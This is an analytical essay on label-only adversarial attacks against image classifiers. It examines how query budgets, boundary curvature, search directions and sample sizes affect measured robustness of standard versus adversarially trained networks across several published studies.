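Standard networks can differ considerably from one another. In the CGBA experiments, SurFree's median perturbation after 5,000 queries was 2.65 on ResNet-50 but 1.96 on VGG16, an older architecture. A difference of that size would raise the hard-label gain by about a third.

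CoaT-Lite, a network that combines convolutions with the attention mechanism used in language models, is a more extreme case. Maho and colleagues (2023) reached a 50% success rate on one version of it with a distortion of 0.19 using white-box attacks and 9.7 using hard-label attacks. Compared with this network, RoBIC's adversarially trained ResNet-50 would have a white-box gain of 13 but a hard-label gain of only 1.02. Someone who relied on the hard-label figures would conclude that adversarial training had almost no effect.

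That comparison is too crude to measure the effect of adversarial training, because both the architectures and the attacks differ. The CoaT-Lite figures come from 100 images and use the best result for each image from four white-box attacks and, separately, from three hard-label attacks. The hard-label attacks, which included SurFree, had 2,000 queries each. The 2023 study describes this budget as enough for convergence, but the CGBA experiments suggest otherwise for SurFree. Its median perturbation on the standard ResNet-50 was 4.42 after 2,500 queries and fell to 0.97 after 20,000. The 9.7 might therefore have been much smaller with more queries.

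### Sixteen networks compared

RoBIC reports a negative correlation between white-box and hard-label robustness across its 16 networks, although adversarial training improved ResNet-50's robustness to both attacks.

A network's hard-label half-distortion H equals its white-box half-distortion W times its inflation. If one network's W is twice another's, its H is smaller only if its inflation is less than half as large. H and W can therefore be negatively related only if differences in how hard the boundary is to find outweigh differences in how far away it is. This is plausible among standard networks, whose white-box distances are all small and whose inflation can be very large. Among them, a hard-label ranking at 5,000 queries may be a poor guide to which network has the closest adversarial images.

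The result also depends on the type of correlation. Suppose the other 15 networks are scattered around the torchvision ResNet-50, with standard deviations of 0.05 for the white-box figure and 1.0 for SurFree's, and lie exactly on a downward-sloping line. Adding the adversarially trained network, which is far ahead on both measures, would raise the ordinary correlation coefficient from −1 to about +0.8. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the networks, would still be −0.65. A negative correlation across a group like this would therefore describe the standard networks and give almost no information about the effect of adversarial training.

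Maho and colleagues give two contradictory explanations of what each half-distortion reveals about a network. Judging by the figures, the white-box half-distortion is the better estimate of the distance to the boundary, because it is much smaller than SurFree's on both ResNet-50s and every successful attack gives an upper bound on that distance. SurFree's half-distortion also depends on how hard the search is, and results at a single budget cannot separate that effect from the distance.

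## Whether flatter decision boundaries help label-only attacks

SurFree's perturbations were about 28 times the size of white-box perturbations on a standard ResNet-50, but only about 4 times on the adversarially trained one. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai found a similar pattern with three other hard-label attacks in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (2021). To explain it, they argue that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from each image but also flattens it, which makes it easier to search with labels alone.

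### The argument and the experiment

The curvature κ of a surface in a given direction is 1 divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle, so a flat surface has κ = 0. Attacks such as HopSkipJump treat the decision boundary around the current point as flat when they estimate its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. If adversarial training lowers the curvature, the boundary is closer to flat and the estimate should be more accurate. The estimate should also stay useful over a longer distance, because a flat surface has the same normal everywhere.

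*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) relies on flatness more than the other attacks do. It estimates the normal much as HopSkipJump does, but it searches along the normal from the original image, whereas HopSkipJump moves its current image along it. On a perfectly flat boundary, one such search with an exact normal would find the nearest adversarial image. Real boundaries bend, so the attacker repeats the process from each new boundary point, using about 1.4 times as many queries in each round as in the last. Reza and colleagues note that GeoDA becomes less effective once the boundary is curved enough.

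In the 2021 experiment, Rahmati and colleagues ran Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA on a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 300 ImageNet images that both networks classified correctly. For a white-box comparison, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 images. DeepFool makes a linear approximation of the network's scores, moves the image to the boundary computed from that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

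DeepFool needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.209 on the standard network and 3.618 on the robust one, so the robustness gain, the ratio of the two, was about 17. The gains for hard-label attacks were lower and rose with the number of queries. GeoDA and HopSkipJump needed almost equal perturbations on the standard network, but GeoDA needed much smaller ones than HopSkipJump on the robust network. DeepFool finished sooner on the robust network, after a median of 2 iterations instead of 4 and a maximum of 4 instead of 15.

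The gain of 17 depends heavily on the small figure for the standard network. The GeoDA paper reports a median of only 0.026 for DeepFool on a standard ResNet-50, an eighth of the later value. RoBIC's white-box half-distortions are about 0.15 and 3.9 when converted to the same scale, and they fit the 2021 figures much better.

Better estimates of the boundary normal cannot fully explain the low hard-label gains, because SurFree never estimates a normal and its gain in RoBIC was only 3.6.

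### Evidence that the boundary is flatter

Rahmati and colleagues cite *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) for the claim that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary. That paper's summary reports a large decrease in the curvature of the loss surface, which differs from the curvature of the decision boundary. For example, rescaling a network's scores changes the curvature of the loss but not the boundary.

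Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, used white-box access to measure the boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, both close to test images and at points between pairs of them. However, the adversarially trained and standard networks differed less in random directions than in the directions where the boundary lies closest. A hard-label attacker who doesn't yet know the close directions probes in random ones, and so benefits less from the flattening.

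### Curvature and distance together

Lower curvature does not necessarily help an attacker if the boundary is also farther from the original image. Suppose the robust network's boundary were an exact copy of the standard one, enlarged 17 times around that image. Its curvature would be 17 times lower. But an attacker who started 17 times farther out would get the same labels at every step, apart from the effect of limits on colour values, and would end with a perturbation 17 times as large. Flatness helps only if curvature falls by a larger factor than distance rises, so the comparison should use the product of curvature and distance.

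This product appears in the theory of HopSkipJump. Let S be the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability, so that the boundary is where S = 0, and let L limit how fast the gradient of S can change from point to point. For probes of length δ in d dimensions, Chen and colleagues prove that the average estimate has a cosine with the true gradient of at least

$$1-\frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

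HopSkipJump sets δ to D/d, where D is the current distance from the original image. The dimension then cancels, leaving

$$1-\frac{9}{8}\left(\frac{L}{\|\nabla S\|}\,D\right)^2$$

The ratio L/‖∇S‖ is an upper limit on the boundary's curvature, so the bound depends on curvature times current distance. The bound guarantees a cosine of 0.9 if this product is at most 0.30, and guarantees nothing useful if it is above 0.94. A robust network has less curvature but a larger D, and the formula alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

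GeoDA's convergence proof requires κr < 1, where r is the smallest distance to the boundary. On a spherical boundary, a round with an exact normal multiplies the excess over r by about (κr)². (The published rate has an additional factor of (1 − κr)/(1 + κr), apparently because one step of the proof uses the radius plus r where the geometry requires the radius minus r.)

DeepFool's iteration counts are the best evidence for Rahmati and colleagues' view. If the robust network behaved like a scaled-up copy of the standard one, DeepFool would take longer steps but about the same number. It took half as many, so the robust network is closer to linear even relative to its larger distance to the boundary. However, DeepFool uses the network's scores, which can be nonlinear on the way to the boundary without the boundary itself being curved.

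### Curvature estimated from labels

In 2025, Sun estimated the curvature of the decision boundary during a label-only attack. Two successive boundary points lie in a two-dimensional slice through the original image. Many circles pass through both points, and each has its own nearest point to the original. Sun's method searches along the curve formed by these nearest points until the label changes, which determines one circle. The method treats the current perturbation as having length 1, so its estimates equal curvature multiplied by distance from the original image.

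Sun reports average logarithms. They must be natural logarithms, because some averages exceed 3, the base-10 logarithm of 1,000, and Sun discarded estimates above 1,000. The table shows typical values for targeted attacks, converted back from logarithms and grouped by the ℓ2 size of the perturbation at the time.

| Network | Perturbation | Curvature × distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0–1 | 0.19 |
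| CIFAR-10, standard | 1–2 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10, seven robust networks | 1–2 | 0.04–0.19 |
| ImageNet, standard | 0–10 | 9.3 |
| ImageNet, standard | 30–40 | 26 |
| ImageNet, three robust networks | 30–40 | 1.2–2.2 |

At equal distances, every robust network has a flatter decision boundary than the standard one. But after the same number of queries, the attacker is usually farther from the original image on a robust network. On CIFAR-10, the product for four of the seven robust networks at perturbations of 1–2 (0.15 to 0.19) is nearly the same as for the standard network at 0–1 (0.19). For the other three, it is still four to five times lower. On ImageNet, the product is four to eight times lower for the robust networks at distances of 30–40 than for the standard network at 0–10.

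The ImageNet figures therefore favour the flatness argument only for targeted attacks, and GeoDA is untargeted. For untargeted attacks on the standard ImageNet network, Sun's values are far lower, between 0.4 and 1.1 at distances up to 40. Sun gives no untargeted values for robust networks, so the comparison directly relevant to the 2021 experiment is missing.

The estimates also depend on the attack. Raising the initial number of probes from 10 to 40 lowered the typical value on the standard CIFAR-10 network from 6.0 to 4.4. Sun warns against treating curvature as a measure of attack speed. Untargeted attacks encounter flatter boundaries than targeted ones and converge faster, but robust networks have flatter boundaries than standard ones and are harder to attack.

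### Sampling noise at small budgets

The bias bound describes the average of infinitely many probes, but HopSkipJump's first round uses only 100. On ImageNet, the cosine between the resulting gradient estimate and the true gradient is about 0.02, even if the boundary is flat. If curvature lowered the cosine for infinitely many probes from 1 to 0.9, the cosine for 100 probes would fall from about 0.020 to 0.018, roughly the loss from sending 81 probes instead of 100.

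The bound is also pessimistic, because L covers the most sharply curved direction while random probes respond mainly to the average over all directions. A probe of length δ typically moves δ/√d toward or away from the boundary. With average curvature κ̄, the boundary bends away by about κ̄δ²/2 over the same length. Setting δ = D/d, the bend is a fraction

$$\frac{\bar{\kappa}D}{2\sqrt{d}}$$

of the typical move. On ImageNet √d is 388, so κ̄D would have to reach the hundreds before curvature changed a large share of the labels. The average is probably much smaller than the extremes, since Paiton and colleagues found both inward and outward curvature at every boundary point they measured, and the two partly cancel.

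HopSkipJump's estimate at a given boundary point should thus be about equally poor on both kinds of network. In *Less is More*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues compared each attack's first gradient estimate with the true gradient on two CIFAR-10 networks. HopSkipJump's average deviation was 5.42 on the standard network and 5.46 on the robust one, while Sign-OPT's was 0.12 and 0.84. This is a weak test because the measure mixes errors of length with errors of direction, but neither attack had a lower deviation on the robust network.

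Flatness can still help in the next stage of the attack, when the attacker moves a long way along the estimated normal. If the boundary curves over that distance, even an exact normal at the starting point leads away from the nearest adversarial image.

### Slow convergence without any difference in curvature

A limited budget can lower the measured gain for HopSkipJump without any difference in curvature, as the flat-boundary calculation showed for SurFree. The table gives the results of HopSkipJump's flat-boundary formula on ImageNet, with DeepFool's 0.209 and 3.618 as the true distances and a starting perturbation of 40 on both networks.

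| Queries | Standard network | Robust network | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 40 | 10.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.6 | 24 | 15.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.8 | 13 | 16.6 |

The gain starts well below the true 17.3 and rises with the budget, as Rahmati and colleagues observed. After 1,000 queries, the attack has made no net progress on the robust network, and the starting point limits the overestimate, as it does with SurFree. If the attack starts from 20 instead of 40 and the attacker keeps the best image found, the gain at 1,000 queries is about 6.

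Real attacks on the standard network are at first slower than calculated. Chen and colleagues measured a median of 9.75 for HopSkipJump on a standard ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries, 2.6 times the calculated figure. With that value and a robust figure of at most 40, the gain would be at most about 4. Curvature may well cause part of this delay, and Chen and colleagues suspected that the smoothness of the boundary affects how many queries an attack needs. The limits on colour values could also contribute. After 20,000 queries their median was 0.84, close to the calculated 0.8, which leaves little of a gap to attribute to curvature at that budget.

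The low gain is therefore weak evidence for the flatness argument. A better test would start both attacks at the same multiple of the white-box distance. If the attack on the robust network still converged faster, its starting point could not be the reason.

### GeoDA's advantage on the robust network

Slow convergence does not explain why GeoDA matched HopSkipJump on one network and beat it on the other. Rahmati and colleagues attribute GeoDA's performance to its explicit assumption that the boundary is flat. But on a perfectly flat boundary, GeoDA should do worse than HopSkipJump if both search in all directions. HopSkipJump keeps the progress from earlier rounds, whereas GeoDA's final perturbation depends only on its last estimate of the normal. With 20,000 queries, GeoDA uses about 5,800 in the last round, which gives an estimate whose cosine with the true normal is about 0.16. Along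 that direction, a flat boundary is about 6.5 times the smallest possible distance away, the reciprocal of the cosine. In the HopSkipJump calculation, the final distance is less than 4 times the smallest possible on both networks.

A more promising explanation is that GeoDA can limit its search to smooth, low-frequency patterns. Rahmati and colleagues (2020) tested it with and without this limit on 350 images and a standard ResNet-50. The table gives median ℓ2 perturbations.

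| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA, all directions | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, low-frequency only | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

The low-frequency limit reduced the perturbation by about 30% at 1,000 queries and 5% at 20,000. The 2021 paper does not specify which version of GeoDA it used. If it used the low-frequency one, GeoDA's advantage could come from the choice of directions.

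Garcia and colleagues found that the choice of search directions matters more on robust networks. They ran the ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump with directions drawn on a coarse grid and enlarged to full size by interpolation. They measured performance by the area under the curve of success rate against queries, up to 25,000 queries at ε = 0.031. The scores appear to be scaled so that RayS gets 1 on every network.

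| Network | HopSkipJump, full size | HopSkipJump, 16 × 16 grid |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.967 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.537 | 0.720 |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.832 | 0.890 |
| ImageNet, robust | 0.344 | 0.777 |

On the robust ImageNet network the coarse grid more than doubled the score, while on the standard one it added 7%. Part of this difference arose because HopSkipJump was already close to RayS on the standard networks and had little room to improve.

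Garcia and colleagues explain the improvement through the image manifold, the small, lower-dimensional part of image space that natural pictures occupy. They say attacks that search in fewer dimensions "turn the strength of adversarial training into a weakness". They argue that such a search stays closer to the manifold, and that robust networks reveal more about it because their gradients follow the visible content of a picture.

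Their own results fit only part of this account. On CIFAR-10, a 4 × 4 grid brought the adversarial images much closer to natural ones on both networks, by a standard statistical measure. But it also lowered the attack's score, from 0.967 to 0.485 on the standard network and from 0.537 to 0.342 on the robust one. Staying near the manifold is therefore not enough to make an attack succeed.

The effect of dimension on sampling noise is a simpler explanation. A 16 × 16 grid with three colour channels has 768 values, compared with ImageNet's 150,528. Using the grid multiplies the expected cosine by 14 times the fraction of the gradient's length that the grid can represent. If a robust network's gradient is smoother, the grid can represent more of it, and the attacker gains more than on a standard network, even if the two networks' boundaries are equally curved. Separating this explanation from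 the flatness argument would require running GeoDA and HopSkipJump with the same set of directions on both networks.

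## Success rates from 5 to 5,000 queries in a 2026 comparison

Most of the experiments so far gave the attacker at least 1,000 queries. An attacker who fears detection may want to stop after a few dozen, which makes a failed attack even harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight hard-label attack variants, with budgets starting at 5 queries, in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (an updated version of their *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*). Each success rate comes from 200 images, so one image changes it by half a percentage point. Most of the tests use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 0.05.

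The variants include HopSkipJump, RayS, and BounceAttack with two different starting points. Another, from *TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), uses the boundary's normal, as HopSkipJump does. It moves along a weighted combination of the normal and the current direction, and finds the weights by binary search. The remaining three are ADBA, which speeds up RayS, and two versions of DPAttack, Liu and colleagues' own method.

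### Comparing two directions without measuring them

Whenever a flip helps, RayS spends about ten queries on a binary search. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) noticed in *ADBA* that an attacker can pick the better of two directions without knowing either distance, by finding one distance at which the first direction fools the network and the second does not.

ADBA flips two neighbouring blocks separately, which gives two candidate directions. The attacker submits an image along each, at the shortest distance r recorded so far. If the network labels both images correctly, the attacker drops both candidates. If it misclassifies exactly one, the attacker keeps that candidate. If it misclassifies both, the attacker halves the distance and tries again, moving in or out until only one image is misclassified or the remaining interval is shorter than 0.002. The distance at which the network misclassified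 the chosen candidate's image becomes the new r.

Let a be the probability that a candidate's boundary lies within the distance being tested. If the two candidates are independent, their labels differ with probability 2a(1 − a). Each test costs two queries, so on average a comparison takes

$$\frac{2}{2a(1-a)}=\frac{1}{a(1-a)}\;\ge\;4$$

queries, with the minimum at a = 1/2. The best distance to test is therefore the median of the possible boundary distances, and a variant called ADBA-md estimates this median from a fitted curve. On a standard ResNet-50, a comparison took 4.55 queries for ADBA and 3.47 for ADBA-md. An average below 4 is possible because the attacker drops many poor pairs after only two queries.

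This saving means that a comparison may select a direction worse than the one it replaces, because the recorded r is only an upper limit on the current direction's boundary distance. Wang and colleagues accept this because checking would double the number of queries and improve the results very little.

On six standard ImageNet networks at ε = 0.05, ADBA succeeded on about 90% of images with 1,000 queries and RayS on about 80%. With 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, ADBA succeeded on 97.9% of images and RayS on 98.8%, but ADBA's median query count was 339, compared with 721 for RayS.

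### A patterned start and a search that follows it

RayS and ADBA both begin by brightening every colour value equally, which seldom fools a network within a small ε. DPAttack instead computes its starting direction from the image, without using any queries. The attacker cuts the image into small square blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, much as JPEG compression does. The attacker then measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from block to block, and adds random noise with the same spread to those strengths. The sign of the resulting change in each colour value gives a direction of +1s and −1s.

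The reasoning is that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary pictures. For ViT-B-32, a standard transformer, Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.81 to 0.93 between sensitivity and variation, depending on the channel. For ResNet-50, the correlation was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, to which the networks were most sensitive.

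The frequency-based start still works well on ResNet-50, where its boundary distance averaged 0.078, compared with 0.518 for RayS's uniform brightening. However, a start made of randomly coloured squares averaged 0.091, and one made of simple segments with alternating signs had a median of 0.072, against 0.069 for the frequency-based start. Most of the benefit on this network therefore seems to come from using a coarse pattern of any kind.

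DPAttack also changes how the search divides the image. RayS and ADBA cut the list of colour values into equal blocks, regardless of the starting direction. Suppose flipping one stretch of values would bring the boundary 5 units closer, and flipping the next would push it 4 units away. Flipping a block that covers both would bring the boundary only 1 unit closer. DPAttack keeps each unbroken run of equal signs in the starting direction together, so it can flip the first stretch and leave the second alone. An ImageNet picture then has roughly 6,000 to 20,000 runs to search instead of 150,528 values. The attacker compares groups of these runs in pairs, as in ADBA.

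Liu and colleagues prove that, after any number of queries, this search matches the signs of the true gradient on average at least as well as equal splitting. The proof assumes that the starting runs carry some information about stretches of the gradient that share a sign. But when they measured convolutional networks, the sign changed at almost every value among the largest 2% of gradient entries. Few runs can fit inside stretches that short, so the proof has little bearing on these entries, which matter most.

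The fixed version of DPAttack uses one block size throughout. Liu and colleagues picked the size with the highest average success rate, which may slightly overstate how well this version performs. The dynamic version starts by trying several block sizes on each image, which uses up queries.

### Results on a standard ResNet-50

The table gives success rates on ImageNet at ε = 0.05.

| Attack | 100 queries | 200 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
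|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| BounceAttack, random start | 16.0% | 17.5% | 18.0% | 18.5% | 19.0% |
| BounceAttack, targeted start | 16.0% | 22.0% | 25.5% | 22.0% | 22.5% |
| TtBA | 7.5% | 10.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| RayS | 25.0% | 51.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 71.0% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack, fixed | 62.0% | 75.5% | 90.0% | 95.5% | 100% |
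| DPAttack, dynamic | 66.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

Several attacks scored 0% with 5 queries, so the network must have classified all 200 images correctly before the attacks. These rates therefore match the definition of attack success rate used for the earlier experiments.

With 5,000 queries, all four sign-flipping attacks fooled the network on every test image, so the choice between them matters only at smaller budgets. The dynamic version of DPAttack had a success rate 41 percentage points higher than RayS at 100 queries and 8 points higher at 1,000.

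DPAttack's advantage is largest in the first few queries. Its fixed version succeeded on 20.5% of images with 5 queries and 37.0% with 10. RayS stayed at 2.0% up to 20 queries and reached 16.5% at 50. ADBA needed 50 queries to reach 22.5%.

RayS is slow at first because it starts with large blocks. After 100 queries, it can have finished testing only blocks of 4,704 values or more, and 4,704 values fill 21 full rows of one colour. A standard network that keeps the same label under these coarse changes may still fail against a finer pattern of the same strength.

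HopSkipJump and both versions of BounceAttack hardly improved after 200 queries, a surprisingly poor result on a standard network. TtBA started slowest but overtook all three by 1,000 queries.

On CIFAR-10, the ranking of the attacks changed with the query budget. With 100 queries against a standard ResNet-18, HopSkipJump succeeded on 37.0% of images and RayS on 13.5%. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 49.5% and RayS on 93.5%.

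### Robust networks at 1,000 queries

The adversarially trained networks that Liu and colleagues used were WideResNets, which have more channels per layer than ordinary ResNets. The table compares attack success rates at 1,000 queries for these networks and the standard ones.

| Attack | ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet, robust WideResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, robust WideResNet |
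|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 20.5% | 10.5% | 49.5% | 4.5% |
| BounceAttack, random start | 18.5% | 10.5% | 53.0% | 3.5% |
| BounceAttack, targeted start | 22.0% | 11.0% | 36.0% | 3.5% |
| TtBA | 32.5% | 3.5% | 77.5% | 1.5% |
| RayS | 89.5% | 44.5% | 93.5% | 20.5% |
| ADBA | 93.5% | 45.0% | 97.0% | 20.0% |
| DPAttack, fixed | 95.5% | 50.5% | 98.0% | 22.5% |
| DPAttack, dynamic | 97.5% | 48.5% | 97.0% | 21.0% |

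Every attack did worse on the robust networks, but the size of the drop varied widely. TtBA did better than HopSkipJump on both standard networks but worse on both robust ones.

The two methods designed to improve on RayS gained little here. ADBA broke one more image than RayS on the robust ImageNet network and one fewer on the robust CIFAR-10 network. The fixed version of DPAttack led RayS by 6 points on ImageNet (Liu and colleagues write more than 7 in their text) and by 2 on CIFAR-10. It also beat ADBA on the robust ImageNet network at every limit they tried between 0.03 and 0.10.

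Liu and colleagues swapped parts of the attack in an ablation test on the robust ImageNet network with 500 queries. DPAttack's full starting procedure raised the success rate when combined with the search that follows the starting pattern, but lowered it when combined with ADBA's older equal-splitting search. The procedure reached 50.5% with the first search and 37.0% with the second, while uniform brightening reached 45.0% with both.

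ADBA and the fixed DPAttack have the same success rates at 1,000 queries as at 500, 45.0% and 50.5%. If the two tests used separate runs, both attacks had levelled off on this network by 500 queries. On the standard ResNet-50, ADBA's success rate rose by 6 percentage points between 500 and 1,000 queries.

### How the difference between the networks shrinks

After a RayS attack with 1,000 queries, the standard ImageNet network still correctly classifies 10.5% of the images it originally got right, and the robust one 55.5%, a 45-point difference in attack success rate. After HopSkipJump with the same budget, the figures are 79.5% and 89.5%. Testing with HopSkipJump alone would therefore make adversarial training look like a minor improvement, because the success rates differ by only 10 points.

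A smaller budget has a similar effect. After 100 queries of RayS, the standard network still correctly classifies 75% of the images it got right before the attack. That is a higher share than the robust network retains after 1,000 queries, so comparing the two at different budgets could make the standard network look more robust.

Liu and colleagues do not report the success rate on the robust network at 100 queries, but their query counts allow an estimate at 91. RayS broke 44.5% of images on that network, and the median successful attack took 91 queries, so it broke about 22% of all images within 91 queries. On the standard network, RayS broke 21% of images with 80 queries and 25% with 100, or about 23% at 91. The networks therefore differ by only about 1 point there.

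The next table repeats this calculation for three other attacks. The figures for the standard network are interpolated between the two nearest budgets.

| Attack | Queries | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust WideResNet-50 | Difference, in points | Difference at 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 149 | 16% | 5% | 11 | 10 |
| RayS | 91 | 23% | 22% | 1 | 45 |
| ADBA | 58 | 27% | 23% | 4 | 48.5 |
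| DPAttack, dynamic | 90 | 65% | 24% | 41 | 49 |

At about 90 queries, RayS and DPAttack broke nearly the same share of images on the robust network, but on the standard network DPAttack broke almost three times as many as RayS. A small budget therefore hides the difference between the networks only when the attack is slow. RayS needed more queries to exploit the standard network's weakness, most of which DPAttack had already found.

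From query 91 to query 1,000, RayS succeeded on another 22% of images against the robust network and another 66% against the standard one. The earliest successes are probably on the images closest to the decision boundary, and both networks have some of these. Adversarial training mainly helps with images that take more queries to attack on a standard network.

The median query count is a misleading measure of robustness because it leaves out images on which the attack failed. For RayS at a budget of 1,000 queries, the median is 226 on the standard network and 91 on the robust one. The robust network appears easier to attack because its median excludes the 55.5% of images on which RayS failed.

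More queries or a better attack can narrow the difference between the two networks' success rates. The standard network's rate cannot rise above 100%, which four attacks reached with 5,000 queries, while the fixed DPAttack broke 50.5% of images on the robust network. Sampling error aside, the true difference at ε = 0.05 is therefore at most about 50 points, and each further image that a stronger attack broke on the robust network would reduce it. The comparison includes no white-box attack that could show how many such images there are. RayS's difference of 45 points may be too large, while HopSkipJump's 10 points would be too small unless almost 90% of the robust network's images are breakable.

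On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump obscures less of the difference between the standard and robust networks. At 1,000 queries, its success rates on the standard ResNet-18 and the robust WideResNet differ by 45 percentage points, compared with 73 for RayS. These differences are less certain, though, because Liu and colleagues do not name the robust network's checkpoint or the ε they used for it.

### Architecture, perturbation limit and sample size

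The two ImageNet networks also differ in architecture, and attack success rates on some other standard networks are much closer to the rate on the robust one. ADBA succeeded on 49.5% of images with 500 queries against DeiT-B, a standard transformer, and on 45.0% with 1,000 queries against the robust WideResNet-50.

The risk of testing with too few queries is even clearer for a large CLIP model, which labels a picture by matching it to text descriptions. Liu and colleagues attacked this model, which had no adversarial training, on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. With 1,000 queries, RayS broke 51.0% of images, which makes the model look nearly as robust as the adversarially trained WideResNet-50, but with 15,000 queries it broke 91.5%.

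The perturbation limit is also unusually large for a test of a robust network. The WideResNet-50 was trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.031), and ε = 0.05 is 1.6 times that. The network may therefore be robust within its training limit on some of the images where the attacks succeeded. A smaller ε would lower the success rates on both networks. It would also make a small query budget even more misleading for the standard network, because the attacker would need more queries to get within the limit.

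A success rate measured on 200 images has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. For the difference between two networks tested on separate samples, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points under RayS and 7 under HopSkipJump. The 45-point difference is clearly larger than the 10-point one, which is only just distinguishable from zero. At 91 queries, the measured difference is 1 point and the true difference could be as large as 9, still far below DPAttack's 41.

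The success rates at different budgets also seem to come from different images. In the 1,000-query test on ResNet-50, RayS had broken about 45% of images by query 226, but in the 200-query test it broke 51%. RayS makes no random choices, so it could not have broken more of the same images with fewer queries. Small differences between neighbouring budgets may therefore reflect the choice of images. DPAttack's 6-point lead over RayS on the robust ImageNet network is too small to show which attack is stronger there, unless both attacks used the same 200 images.

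## Why the same attack gives different figures in different studies

HopSkipJump fooled a standard ImageNet network on about 20% of images in two studies, but on at least half in the paper that introduced the attack. In that paper, Chen and colleagues measured a median ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of their perturbations were within the limit of 0.05 used in the other two studies. At that limit, Chen and Gu found a success rate of 19.9% with 10,000 queries, and Liu and colleagues found 21.0% with 5,000.

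The gap of at least 29 percentage points is too large for chance to explain. Chen and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images, but that gives a margin of error of about 10 points.

### Explanations that do not fit

The studies used different images, and the ten classes that Chen and colleagues selected at random may have been easier to attack than average. But PGD broke all 1,000 of Chen and Gu's images within 0.05, and RayS broke 99.8%, so adversarial versions existed for HopSkipJump to find.

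The networks probably did not differ much either, because RayS performed similarly in both tests. It succeeded on nearly every image, and its successful attacks took a median of 296 queries in Chen and Gu's test and 252 in Liu and colleagues' test with a budget of 3,000 queries.

Alternatively, the later studies may have run the ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump and measured the result in ℓ∞. Chen and Gu mention the ℓ∞ version but do not state which one they used. However, in the original experiments, the ℓ2 version reached a median ℓ2 perturbation of 2.30 after 5,000 queries. Spread over 150,528 colour values, that is a root-mean-square change of 0.006. If the changes follow a bell curve, the largest is about 4.5 times that, or 0.027, which is still within the limit. Sign-OPT also minimises ℓ2 distance, and it succeeded on 36.0% of Chen and Gu's images, compared with 19.9% for HopSkipJump.

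The starting point seems to matter little. Liu and colleagues ran BounceAttack, a related method, from two starting points, and its success rates after 5,000 queries were 19.0% and 22.5%.

The stopping rule doesn't explain the gap either. Chen and Gu stopped each attack as soon as the perturbation was within the limit, which cannot lower the success rate. A study could undercount successes by taking the attacker's last image instead of the best one, because each move temporarily takes the image farther from the original. But after 5,000 queries, a move adds at most about 25% to the perturbation, which would raise a perturbation of 0.017 to only 0.021.

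Liu and colleagues also chose the number of probes per round by grid search, because HopSkipJump cannot succeed with fewer than 100 queries at the default of 100 probes. If the search included the default at the larger budgets, this should have helped HopSkipJump.

### An attack that stalls after one or two moves

The query counts are more informative. On ImageNet, each binary search in the ℓ∞ version takes 35 queries. The first move uses 100 probes, with a binary search before and after them, so it ends after about 170 queries. Chen and Gu's median successful attack on ResNet-50 took 183 queries. On Inception v3, another standard network, the median was 362, close to the end of the second move. In Liu and colleagues' tests with budgets of 1,000 and 3,000 queries, the median was about 150.

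Half of the successes therefore came within the first move or two, and thousands of further queries added few more. In the original experiments, the median perturbation kept falling, from 0.057 after 1,000 queries to 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. The attack in the later studies seems to have stalled rather than just progressed more slowly.

Rounding could cause such a stall. HopSkipJump's probes are 1/d as long as the current perturbation, where d is the number of colour values. With an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.05 on ImageNet, a probe changes a typical value by

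$$\frac{0.05}{150{,}528\times\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 10^{-9}$$

Computers usually store images for neural networks as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so adding 10⁻⁹ changes nothing. Only nearly black values, below about 0.02, change. Rounding therefore removes most of the probe, and the network may return the same label for every probe in the round. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is large enough not to be lost to rounding.

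This fits Chen and Gu's results, in which HopSkipJump broke nearly every image on CIFAR-10 but few on ImageNet. However, the original ImageNet experiment should have had the same problem, unless its settings differed from the published formula. The instructions for the original code, copied on Ecosyste.ms, require TensorFlow, which also uses 32-bit numbers by default. The example in those instructions covers only CIFAR-10.

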